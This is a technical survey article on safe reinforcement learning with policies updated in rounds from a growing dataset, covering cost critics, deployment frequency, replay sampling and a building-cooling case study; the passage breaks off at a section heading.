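# Updating policies in batches from a growing dataset in safe online reinforcement learning

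## The learning loop and the data it builds up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the results. The agent receives a numerical reward for each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, to track events the designer wants to keep rare, such as a collision or an overheated motor. The agent must earn its reward while keeping its total cost under a limit. In online safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns by acting in the environment itself, so the collisions it causes while learning also count.

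Acting is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so many methods record every step the agent takes and train on the whole record again each time they update the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. This greatly reduces the interaction needed, but most of the record then comes from policies the agent no longer follows. The method has to use that record to predict the safety cost of a policy that has never acted.

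### The problem and its limit

Researchers usually formulate the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) bases its review of the field on this formulation. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

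At each step of a CMDP the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a cost c, which is zero or positive, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later steps, so that a reward or cost t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value. With a cost limit d, the task is to find the policy that will

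maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where both sums run over all future steps and E is the average over everything random in the policy and the environment.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of each episode. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use simulated walking robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold, with a limit of 5 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy that exceeds the threshold on ten steps in every second episode, and never in the others, has an average cost of 5 and so meets the limit. A CMDP therefore suits harms that a designer can accept up to a set average, but it guarantees nothing about the worst single episode.

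Li and colleagues also point out that d applies to both the cost of collecting data (training cost) and the cost of the learned policy in a separate evaluation (test cost). A method can far exceed d in training and still meet it in the evaluation if the policy learns caution through many collisions.

### Critics and the Bellman update

A transition is one recorded step (s, a, r, c, s′). A method uses transitions to train two critics, usually neural networks. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) predicts the total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost.

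Training a critic does not require whole episodes. The Bellman equation relates neighbouring steps: the total cost from here equals the cost of this step plus the discounted total from the next state. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the standard update for a cost critic, which for a single transition reads

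Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)].

Here a′ is the action that the policy under evaluation would choose in s′, and α is a step size. Suppose a robot brushes a wall, so c = 1. The critic currently predicts 3 for this state and action and 4 for the next pair, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The term in brackets, called the target, is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The new estimate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 3.16, a tenth of the way from the old estimate to the target.

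With a neural network, the method takes gradient steps that reduce the squared difference between prediction and target over many transitions at once. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, do this with a series of regressions on a fixed dataset. They compute a target for every stored transition, fit a critic to the targets, recompute the targets with the new critic, and repeat.

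Old data can be reused because c and s′ depend on the environment and the action, not on which policy chose the action. Only a′ depends on the policy being evaluated, and a computer can calculate it without moving the robot. A transition from the first day of training can therefore help evaluate a policy from the hundredth. But if the data include few examples of a′ in states like s′, Q_c(s′, a′) is little better than a guess, and the update carries its error, called extrapolation error, into the estimate for the previous step.

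### The loop

A round consists of collecting data with a fixed policy and then updating the policy. In outline:

```
D ← any initial data;  π ← initial policy
for each round:
    deploy π and hold it fixed
    collect B transitions (s, a, r, c, s′)
    add them to D
    train the reward critic and the cost critic on batches from D
    train a candidate π′ for high predicted reward
        with predicted cost at most d
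    check π′;  if it passes, π ← π′
```

D is the accumulated dataset, π the deployed policy and π′ the candidate policy. The word "batch" has two meanings in this literature, both used above. It can mean the B transitions that arrive together in a round, or the small random samples from D used for each gradient step.

Robotics offers current examples, though they optimize only for task success and have no cost limit. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) ran 10 to 20 rounds of 200 episodes each on six simulated manipulation tasks. Methods that trained a critic on all the collected data did much better than methods that imitated the robot's own episodes, even when the imitation methods used only successful episodes. A critic can learn from failures, while imitation has to either discard or copy them. On a real robot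 that had to hang tape on a hook, three rounds raised the success rate by 30%.

Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, use a similar loop with a human operator who steps in when the robot fails. In most of their real-robot tasks, each round after the first has 50 evaluation episodes without intervention and 50 supervised ones. They hold the policy fixed within a round partly because stable behaviour is better for physical hardware, and partly so that all the outcomes in a round measure the same policy. The second reason matters even more under a cost limit, because an average over a changing policy would not describe any of the policies that produced it. A system can also keep all its data without training every component on all of it. In *Mulligan*, the critic learns from every recorded frame, while the policy network learns only from frames that the human controlled in successful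 episodes. Adding the robot's own successes to the policy's training data lowered the success rate.

### Four regimes

Related methods differ from this loop in how often they change the acting policy and in what they do with old data. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) measures the first difference by counting deployments, the distinct policies that collect data during learning.

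| Regime | When the acting policy changes | Old data | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | After each fresh batch | Not kept after the update | Typically hundreds or more |
| Continual replay | Every step or every few steps | Kept in a replay buffer, often with the oldest dropped when it fills | 100,000 to 1 million for soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method |
| Growing-batch | After each large batch | Kept and pooled | 5–10 in the experiments of Matsushima and colleagues |
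| Offline | Never during training | One fixed dataset | Effectively one, which collects the dataset before training |

The boundaries between online, growing-batch and offline learning are matters of degree. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a generic replay algorithm that collects S transitions and takes G gradient steps in each iteration. With S = 1, G = 1 and a buffer that holds one transition, it is classic Q-learning, which uses each transition once and then discards it. With S = 0 and a full buffer, it is offline learning. With large S and G and a buffer that never drops anything, it is the growing-batch loop. Le and colleagues remark that one can view even a continual-replay method as running a small growing-batch procedure in every round.

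The vocabulary goes back to a 2012 chapter, "Batch Reinforcement Learning", by Sascha Lange, Thomas Gabel and Martin Riedmiller. As Levine and colleagues recount, "batch reinforcement learning" could mean either learning from one fixed dataset or consuming one batch after another, so the chapter distinguished "pure" from "growing" batch learning. "Offline" is now the usual word for the pure kind. The growing kind has several names. Laroche and Tachet des Combes call it "multi-batch" in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Matsushima and colleagues call it "semi-batch", and the two robotics groups call it "batch online". All three terms refer to learning in rounds, with the policy fixed during each round.

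Most methods for CMDPs are on-policy because, as Li and colleagues explain, each update can enforce the limit directly when the policy that collects the data is also the one being trained. However, every update needs new data. Growing-batch learning needs less interaction and leaves a pause between deployments. In *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023) value this pause because engineers can use it to examine a policy's performance and risks before it acts. The drawback is that a bad policy keeps acting until the round ends or someone stops it, whereas a continually updated agent can correct a bad policy within moments.

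### What the dataset contains

After several rounds no single policy accounts for the data. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, describe a replay buffer as a weighted mixture. If policy πᵢ supplied a share wᵢ of the transitions and visits state s with frequency ρᵢ(s), then states and actions in the data follow the distribution

μ(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s).

This mixture is the behaviour policy of the accumulated dataset. After ten rounds of equal size, every wᵢ is one tenth, so the most recently deployed policy supplied a tenth of the data and the nine earlier policies supplied the rest. The candidate policy still in training supplied none. If each round were instead twice as large as the one before, the latest deployed policy's share would always be more than half.

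The latest policy's one-tenth share of the dataset is an average over states, and its share can be very different in particular places. Suppose it spends 20% of its steps in a narrow passage where each of the nine earlier policies spent 1%. It then supplies about 69% of the data from the passage (0.20 out of 0.29), while the data from places it has abandoned comes almost entirely from the earlier policies. The size of the dataset is therefore a poor measure of how well it covers the places where a candidate policy will go.

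Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the candidate policy would produce. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it begins as soon as a method uses replay, and with a fixed dataset it can grow without bound. During each update, a growing-batch learner has a fixed dataset, like an offline learner, but the next deployment adds data from the new policy. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) uses the age of the oldest policy with data in the buffer as a rough measure of the shift.

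Levine and colleagues use a result from imitation learning to illustrate how much fresh data can matter. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every state in its data but still errs with probability ε. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows as H²ε if the data came from another policy, and as Hε if the learner's own policy visited the states. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, these terms are 100 and 1, which correspond to an error at every step and one error per episode. The first bound is larger because one mistake carries the learner into unfamiliar states, where its error rate no longer holds and further mistakes follow. These are worst-case bounds, and learners often make fewer mistakes on real tasks.

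The deployed policy can also determine how much data arrives. Laroche and Tachet des Combes consider services such as dialogue systems, where people who had a bad experience don't return for the next round. In their model, each participant brings in a random number of participants for the next batch. If that number averages less than one under the long-run policy, the pool almost surely empties and learning stops. If it averages more than one, the pool has some chance of growing geometrically.

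Theory does not yet cover this kind of reuse. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) proves error guarantees for critics that use each transition in only one regression, and for critics that reuse one fixed dataset of independent samples. It leaves out the general case, in which stored transitions re-enter later regressions. The growing-batch loop belongs to that case, as do SAC and its relatives. This case is difficult because the targets come from a critic already fitted to the same transitions, so the errors in the targets are not independent of the data.

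### Why cost tolerates less error than reward

The reward and cost critics both suffer from distribution shift, but the consequences differ. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a very inaccurate reward estimate can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the critic predicts 15 and 12, the agent still picks the better one. The cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so its absolute value matters. If the limit is 5, the true cost is 5.5 and the critic predicts 4.8, the method accepts a policy that breaks the limit, even though this error is smaller than either reward error. The error also misdirects training, because many methods raise the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier, λ) when the predicted cost is above the limit and lower it when the prediction is below.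 In this example, λ would fall when it should rise.

When reward alone decides the choice, reward estimates only need to rank the options correctly. Near the cost limit, a policy has to give up some reward to reduce cost, so the size of the reward differences also matters. But the reward objective has no equivalent of the fixed limit d.

The critic's errors also tend to be underestimates, because a policy trained to keep predicted cost low tends to choose actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Gao and colleagues compared critics' predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes in two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, and found consistent underestimates in both. Both methods are on-policy, so fresh data alone does not remove the bias. Wu and colleagues found severe underestimates in a cost-limited version of SAC, which trains on replayed data, and its policies often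 exceeded the limit.

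## Choosing how often to change the deployed policy

When a cost critic underestimates costs, the error can persist until a policy that relies on the estimate acts and the learner observes the real costs. The update schedule then affects how soon the learner can correct the error. The designer has to decide how many rounds to run, how much data to collect in each, and whether to train on old data as well or only on the latest batch.

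Suppose the budget is one million steps, and a newly deployed policy causes 2 violations per 1,000 steps, which is over the limit. It causes about 400 violations before the next update can correct it if each round lasts 200,000 steps, but about 20 if each round lasts 10,000. The shorter rounds split the budget into 100 rounds instead of 5, however, so engineers have to check twenty times as many candidate policies before deployment, and each check is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck.

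Short rounds also give a less precise estimate of a policy's violation rate. Suppose the limit is 1.5 violations per 1,000 steps and violations occur independently. A count that averages 20 typically varies by 4 or 5, so an operator can't reliably distinguish this policy from one that causes the permitted 15 after one short round. In the long round, the expected count is 400 against a permitted 300, and it typically varies by only 20. The expected count is already 100 against a permitted 75 after 50,000 steps, so an operator who monitors the running count and can interrupt the round can stop it well before 400 violations occur.

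### Fresh data or the whole record

On-policy methods, which discard their data after each update, can measure the current policy's cost by averaging over the episodes it has just completed. If 100 episodes average a cost of 5.6 against a limit of 5, the policy is probably over the limit, and the method can raise the weight on cost without using a critic's estimate. This measurement applies only to the policy that collected the data, so the updated policy's cost is still a prediction until that policy has been run.

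Reusing data can make training safer by reducing the number of steps a learner needs. A learner that needs a million steps at 1 violation per 1,000 causes 1,000 violations in training. One that reuses its data and needs only 200,000 steps would cause fewer violations in total as long as its rate stayed below 5 per 1,000, although a rate that high might itself break the limit. Reuse therefore reduces total violations if the reduction in steps outweighs the increase in violations per step caused by poorer cost estimates.

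Laroche and Tachet des Combes point out that some algorithms, including simple ones that plan with a learned model of the environment, can produce worse policies from larger datasets, even on average. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a practical case in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They had about ten times as much data from a building's old rule-based controller as from their own learning system. The old controller was deterministic and rarely varied its settings, so they could not use its data to separate the effect of a setting from that of the conditions in which the controller chose it. Their model failed to learn how the number of running water pumps affected energy use. They dropped the old controller's data and trained only on the learning system's.

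Stored transitions also become outdated when the environment starts responding differently to actions. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues controlled, chillers lost efficiency as their heat exchangers fouled and regained it at once after cleaning, and temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them.

A method can also use old data for only part of its training. Matsushima and colleagues' BREMEN algorithm trains its model of the environment on all the data but initializes each new policy by imitating only the latest batch.

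### Counting deployments

An algorithm that deploys I policies in turn and collects B transitions with each uses I × B transitions in total. Sample efficiency means keeping I × B low. Matsushima and colleagues proposed another measure, deployment efficiency, which means keeping I low. They argue that safety methods often lose their guarantees in practice when they use neural networks, so someone has to validate each policy before it acts. The work of validation then grows with the number of policies and hardly at all with the number of steps each one takes.

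In experiments on four simulated walking and running tasks, each algorithm was limited to 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 transitions each. BREMEN learned successful policies under this limit, while SAC and three other methods often made no progress. When SAC was allowed its usual hundreds of thousands of deployments, it learned more than BREMEN from the same number of transitions. ME-TRPO, which also learns a model of the environment, normally uses 100 to 300 deployments.

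The tasks had no cost limit, so the experiments do not show how many violations either schedule would cause. The deployment count also ignores the size of each change, so a small adjustment counts the same as a completely new way of walking. Deploying fewer policies reduces the work of checking them, but does not bound the harm any one policy could cause.

Errors also last longer when there are few deployments. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues note that learners that deploy rarely often cannot correct overestimated values for actions outside their data. They also note that growing-batch learners tend to do worse than fully online ones because they cover fewer states and actions. The corresponding error for a cost critic is to underestimate an action's cost, which only a deployment that tries the action can reveal.

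### How far one deployment can reach

In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked how few deployments a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. They studied linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action (d is not the cost limit here). Each episode has H steps. All rounds have the same size, which is fixed in advance and may grow only polynomially with d, H and the required accuracy. Without that restriction, one very large round would be enough, because the learner could try exponentially many policies at once.

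Their lower bounds apply to the worst case:

- If every deployed policy is deterministic, the learner needs at least on the order of dH deployments.
- If it may deploy any policy, including random mixtures, it needs at least on the order of H / ⌈log_d(NH)⌉, where N is the number of episodes per round. This is roughly H, up to a logarithmic factor.

A corridor of 100 rooms shows where these numbers come from. Each room has ten doors. One leads to the next room, and the other nine end the episode. A policy that picks doors at random gets the first five right about once in 100,000 episodes. Deploying it for 100,000 episodes therefore reveals about five correct doors, and the next policy can use those and pick at random from the sixth room on. Crossing the whole corridor takes about 20 such deployments. Running ten times as many episodes per deployment would reveal only one more door each time.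 Deterministic policies can need about 900 deployments, because each one picks the same door in a given room in every episode, and each room has nine wrong doors to rule out.

Now suppose that choosing a wrong door causes a collision. Nearly every episode of the 20 large rounds then ends in a collision, for a total of almost two million. A learner that changes its policy after every episode never repeats a mistake, so it has at most about 900 collisions. In this example, fewer deployments mean far more harm in training. Large rounds are safe only if the policy that collects their data is already safe, and such a policy may discover little.

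Huang and colleagues mention medical treatment as a real example of this structure. If the treatment at one stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, and the clinic learns little about the next stage. The difficulty remains even when the environment follows the same rules at every step, because the agent may be unable to reach some states until it has learned how. The difficulty is smaller if episodes start from a wide range of states, or if the agent can reach every state within a few steps.

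Their algorithms come close to these bounds by exploring one time step at a time, collecting enough data on the early steps before trying to learn about later ones. With deterministic policies, using more deployments can greatly reduce the size of each round. If ε is the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward, the required round size grows as H⁹d⁶/ε⁴ with 2dH + 1 deployments and as H⁵d³·⁶/ε²·⁴ with 6dH + 1, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore makes each round about 5 times as large with 6dH + 1 deployments, compared with 16 times with 2dH + 1. Adding deployments beyond 6dH + 1 reduces the round size only slightly.

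Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of batches a learner needs can grow with the dimension of the problem, even when it can query any state and action directly. Each query returns the exact reward and transition probabilities, and the long-run value of each action is a linear function of d features. If the total number of queries grows only polynomially with d, some problems need a number of batches that grows at least as fast as log log d. Earlier work had shown that one batch can be too few in such problems, but its examples needed only two, which left open whether any chance to adapt would be enough.

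That growth is extremely slow. For a million features, taking the natural logarithm twice gives 2.6. The bound shows that no fixed number of batches works for every problem, but it can't be used to predict whether a given robot needs 5 rounds or 50. It applies to estimating the value of a given policy as well as to finding a good one. Estimating a policy's cost is the same calculation with costs in place of rewards, so it can also need several batches.

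### Limiting the damage from each change

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues sketch a version of their problem called "Safe DE-RL" (DE-RL stands for deployment-efficient reinforcement learning). It adds the condition

J(πᵢ₊₁) ≥ J(πᵢ) − ε,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and ε is now the largest permitted drop from one deployment to the next. The allowance leaves room for exploration. It limits lost reward, however, and places no separate limit on cost. Small losses can also add up, since ten successive changes could lower the reward by as much as 10ε. Huang and colleagues describe the right definition of safety in this setting as an open problem.

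To meet the condition, the system trains two policies after each round: a pessimistic one that avoids actions the data cover poorly, and an optimistic one that seeks them out. At the start of each episode, it picks the optimistic policy with probability α and the pessimistic one otherwise, and follows that policy until the episode ends. The loss from exploration is then at most proportional to α. But only a fraction α of the episodes explore, so a round needs 1/α times as many episodes to gather the same amount of exploratory data as one where every episode explores, or 20 times as many at α = 0.05.

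The same mixing could keep the expected cost within a limit, because the mixture's expected cost is a weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. If the cautious policy has an expected cost of 4 per episode, the exploratory one 14, and the limit is 5, then the system can explore in up to a tenth of its episodes. But this calculation requires knowing both costs before the system has run either policy.

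*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) has a separate constraint and assumes the learner starts with one policy known to be safe. The learner deploys a new policy only if that policy meets the constraint under a pessimistic estimate, and otherwise falls back on the safe one. In problems with linear structure, every deployed policy meets the constraint with high probability, and the number of fallbacks grows only logarithmically with the number of iterations.

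Another approach lets later policies take more risk if cautious earlier ones earned more than required. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) require the average reward of all policies so far to stay above a threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the first policy earns 110, the second may fall to 90. They tested the rule with 1, 2 and 5 deployments on a document-labelling dataset adapted for recommendation. When the original policy was poor, the share of recommendations that went to new items rose from 9.1% with one deployment to 10.8% with five, while the reward fell from 9% above the original policy's to 3% above. None of the 30 runs violated the threshold. When the original policy was already nearly optimal, 2 of 30 runs with five deployments did. The rule suits a business that can offset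 a bad month with a good one, but not an application where each deployed policy must meet a safety limit by itself.

All these rules restrict which policy comes next. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, instead choose when to change the deployed policy. They set a limit b on the expected number of updates that replace a policy with a worse one. From records of past training runs, they estimate how much each possible update would gain and how likely it is to make the policy worse. An algorithm then selects the update times with the highest expected value within the limit.

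Over a horizon of T periods, the best waiting time is approximately

log(T/b) / (μ²/2σ²),

where μ is the average rate at which new candidates improve and σ measures how much that improvement varies. Steady improvement justifies frequent updates, and erratic improvement calls for longer waits. Tighter safety is surprisingly cheap: with T = 1,000, cutting b from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the wait by only about 25%.

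In a simulation with steady improvement and b = 0.01, the chosen schedule achieved 82% of the gain available from updating in every period, compared with 53% for the best schedule with equal intervals. However, Zhou and colleagues assume that the deployed policy does not affect the data available for training. In growing-batch learning, the deployed policy collects those data, so postponing a deployment also delays the data the learner would get from it. Their budget also counts harmful updates regardless of size, so a slight decline uses as much of it as a severe one.

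### When bad policies drive people away

A bad round can also reduce the number of participants in the next one, as in the recruitment model of Laroche and Tachet des Combes. If each participant brings an average of g participants into the next round, the expected number is multiplied by g every round. Starting from 1,000 participants, the expected number after ten rounds is about 350 if g = 0.9 and about 2,600 if g = 1.1.

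Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that the pool almost surely empties if each subject brings in, on average, one new subject or fewer under the long-run policy, and can grow geometrically if the average is higher. These are the only two outcomes, unless every subject brings in exactly one other. Even when the average is above one, the pool can die out by chance, especially if it is small or the number of recruits varies a lot.

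When recruitment depends on performance, a bad policy lowers the reward of its own round and also drives away subjects whose data could have helped to repair it. But if the current policy is below the threshold, the pool will empty even if the operator is always cautious. Laroche and Tachet des Combes therefore suggest estimating, between rounds, how recruitment depends on performance, so that the operator can take risks when recruitment has to rise and be cautious when survival matters most.

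They also recommend running two or more policies side by side, including an earlier one that is safe. Suppose the safe policy brings in an average of 1.1 new subjects for each one it serves, and an untested policy turns out to bring in 0.6. If the untested policy serves everyone, 1,000 subjects become 600. If it serves 100 of them and the safe policy serves the rest, they become 1,050, and the service still collects data on the untested policy.

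The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that recruitment depends only on each subject's latest experience. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that a system's general reputation also matters, and that a few systems have become popular because their failures were entertaining. The model also measures harm only through lost users, so it leaves out injuries to patients who stay in treatment.

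### A cooling controller that learns every day

Luo and colleagues' system combined frequent updates with a safe older controller. Researchers from DeepMind and Google, working with the building-management company Trane, used it to run the chilled-water plants of a university and of a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The system chose new settings every five minutes, which yielded about 300 transitions a day, and retrained daily on the data collected so far.

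At each decision the system generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules on its actions. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 constrained sensor readings, such as water temperatures. The system discarded a combination if any predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, crossed its limit. It usually picked the remaining combination with the best cautious energy estimate, but explored in 5% of decisions. The limits applied to individual readings over the next 15 minutes, whereas a constrained Markov decision process limits expected total cost.

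Several safeguards lay outside the learned model. The building's own control system checked each action and could change it. Before deploying a new model, engineers tested whether it correctly predicted a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low demand. An operator had to switch the learning system on and could switch it off at any time. Control returned automatically to the old rule-based controller if the learning system broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no allowed action.

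Luo and colleagues tested the learning system against the old controller by alternating them daily for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learning system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller.

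Alternating days kept the old controller ready to take over and let it serve as a comparison under nearly the same conditions. But the experiment cannot show that daily retraining was the right interval. Savings grew over time, and Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather could explain the growth. They had no time to test any part of the system separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

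A newer design updates just as often but has not yet controlled a building. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel cooling valves that retrains each night on a small on-site computer. It scores each candidate policy on Sunday data left out of training, and operators can restore the previous policy by copying a file. A fixed rule limits each valve command to a change of 10 percentage points per five-minute step. When Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of records through a basic version of the nightly learner, its valve settings drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's. They then added a penalty that keeps each candidate close to the deployed policy.

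So far both generations of their controller have run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs its recommendations while the old controller keeps operating the valves. A bad update is therefore harmless, but all the new data come from the old controller, so the nightly learner gets no measurements of how its own policy would affect the building.

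## Storing transitions and training on them repeatedly

In shadow mode, the system records the learner's recommended settings but does not apply them. A critic trained as if they had been applied would credit them with results they did not cause. The same error can occur in any dataset where a safety mechanism sometimes overrides the policy, and later training cannot correct it unless the system stored the action it actually carried out.

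### What to record with each transition

| Item to store | Later step that needs it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, separate from reward | Training the cost critic | Nobody can apply a new limit or a new λ to old data |
| Executed action, proposed action, and whether a fallback acted | Training the critics | The critic learns that a dangerous proposal is safe |
| Policy version | Measuring one policy's cost, adjusting λ | The average mixes several policies |
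| Probability of the chosen action | Off-policy evaluation by reweighting | Someone has to estimate the probability later, which adds error |
| Time | Detecting changes in the environment | Nobody can separate outdated transitions from current ones |
| Reason the episode ended | Computing the critic's target | The critic treats a rescue as a safe finish |

Suppose a robot's policy proposes full speed towards a wall and a safety filter brakes instead. If the system stores the proposal with the outcome of braking, the cost critic learns that full speed is harmless there. Storing the braking action gives a correct transition, but then the data contain no example of what the policy would have done alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) calls this gap policy-filter mismatch. It stores the data the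 filter produces and adds a training term to reduce the corrections the policy needs. A flag marking when the filter replaced an action also matters for off-policy evaluation, because the policy's probability for its own proposal does not apply to the replacement.

The reason for ending an episode matters most when a person intervenes. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who stop a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last state has a cost of zero, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. If the method treats the stop as a normal ending, the critic's target includes no cost for that step or afterwards, so the critic learns to rate the most dangerous state in the episode as safe.

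Adjusting λ requires the cost of the current policy, not the average over all past ones. The SafeSAC-H algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) therefore computes this update only from recent entries in its replay buffer. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues keep each round's transitions in a separate buffer, which identifies the policy version that collected them, and pool the buffers for training. They also attach a teacher's advice, such as the action an expert would have chosen, to individual transitions.

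A correct cost label can still be hard to learn from if it appears only at the moment of the accident. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), a cost critic for simulated highway driving predicted almost no cost for cars dangerously close to others, because all the recorded cost was at the final unsafe step. With γ = 0.99, the critic should predict about 0.9 when a cost of 1 is certain to occur ten steps later. Bellman updates can in principle carry the cost back to earlier steps, but each update moves it only one step. When the paper's method spread the cost over the steps before the accident, predictions rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

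### Which transitions to train on

Uniform sampling gives every stored transition the same chance of entering the next batch, so transitions collected earlier are used more often in total. If ten rounds each add the same number of transitions and are each followed by the same number of gradient steps, training uses each first-round transition about 29 times as often as each tenth-round one (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9, against 0.1). Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, identify this imbalance as a source of primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit its early experience.

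Rare costs make training noisy. If 0.1% of transitions carry a cost, a uniformly sampled batch of 256 has about a 77% chance (0.999²⁵⁶) of containing none of them, and even a batch of 2,048 has a 13% chance. Over many batches the costly transitions appear in the right proportion, so this sampling doesn't introduce bias. But a network that predicts zero for every immediate cost is right 99.9% of the time, so its average error looks excellent. Tracking the error on costly transitions separately can catch this.

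Prioritised replay samples a transition more often when the critic predicts it badly. The chance of selection is proportional to |δ|^α, where δ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's prediction and its target. Setting α = 0 gives uniform sampling. With α = 0.6, a transition with ten times the error is about four times as likely to be selected. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) combines the TD errors of the reward and cost critics because its risk costs were nearly always close to zero, with occasional spikes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases priority on how extreme the reward and cost are, so a severe collision can keep its priority after the critic has learned to predict it.

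Sampling some outcomes more often than they occur changes the problem the learner solves. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, worked this out for Q-learning with a separate value for each state and action. Let p be the true probability of an outcome after some action, v the share of that action's updates that come from replay, and w the share of those replays in which the outcome occurs. The learner behaves as if the outcome had probability

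(1 − v)p + vw.

Suppose an action causes a collision 1% of the time. If half of its updates come from replay and every replayed transition is a collision, learning proceeds as if the collision probability were 50.5%. Szlak and Shamir proved that learning still converges if the replay probabilities converge, but to the solution of this altered problem. They then deliberately replayed the worst outcomes of unpredictable actions and obtained safer policies in two small grid worlds without changing the objective.

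Under a cost limit, the same distortion can make an acceptable policy appear far over the limit, which raises λ and reduces reward unnecessarily. Importance weights correct this by shrinking the effect of each oversampled transition. Suppose a method reserves 10% of each batch for the 0.1% of transitions that carry a cost. It samples them 100 times as often as uniform sampling would, so it multiplies their loss by 0.01. The average gradient is then the same as under uniform sampling, but every batch of 256 contains about 26 transitions that carry a cost.

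Recent-first sampling favours the states that the latest policy visits, but it makes less use of older data that may still be useful. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) measured the effect of leaving out older data on a simulated walking robot in an unchanging environment. Training on only the newest 10,000 transitions gave an average return of 735, compared with 936 for the full history.

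A method can also fix the shares of old and new data in each batch. RLPD, the algorithm in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), takes half of each batch from an existing dataset and half from the agent's own experience. The robotics software suite *SERL* (2024) adopted this rule, which favors transitions from whichever source is smaller. With 10,000 old transitions and 1,000 new ones, each new transition is sampled ten times as often as each old one, and the ratio reverses once there are 100,000 new transitions. RLPD was not very sensitive to the exact shares, although taking only 25% from the old data made learning less efficient and more variable on tasks with rare rewards. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) objects that the rule ignores how useful each transition is to the current policy, and selects transitions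 actively instead.

### How a careful agent forgets danger

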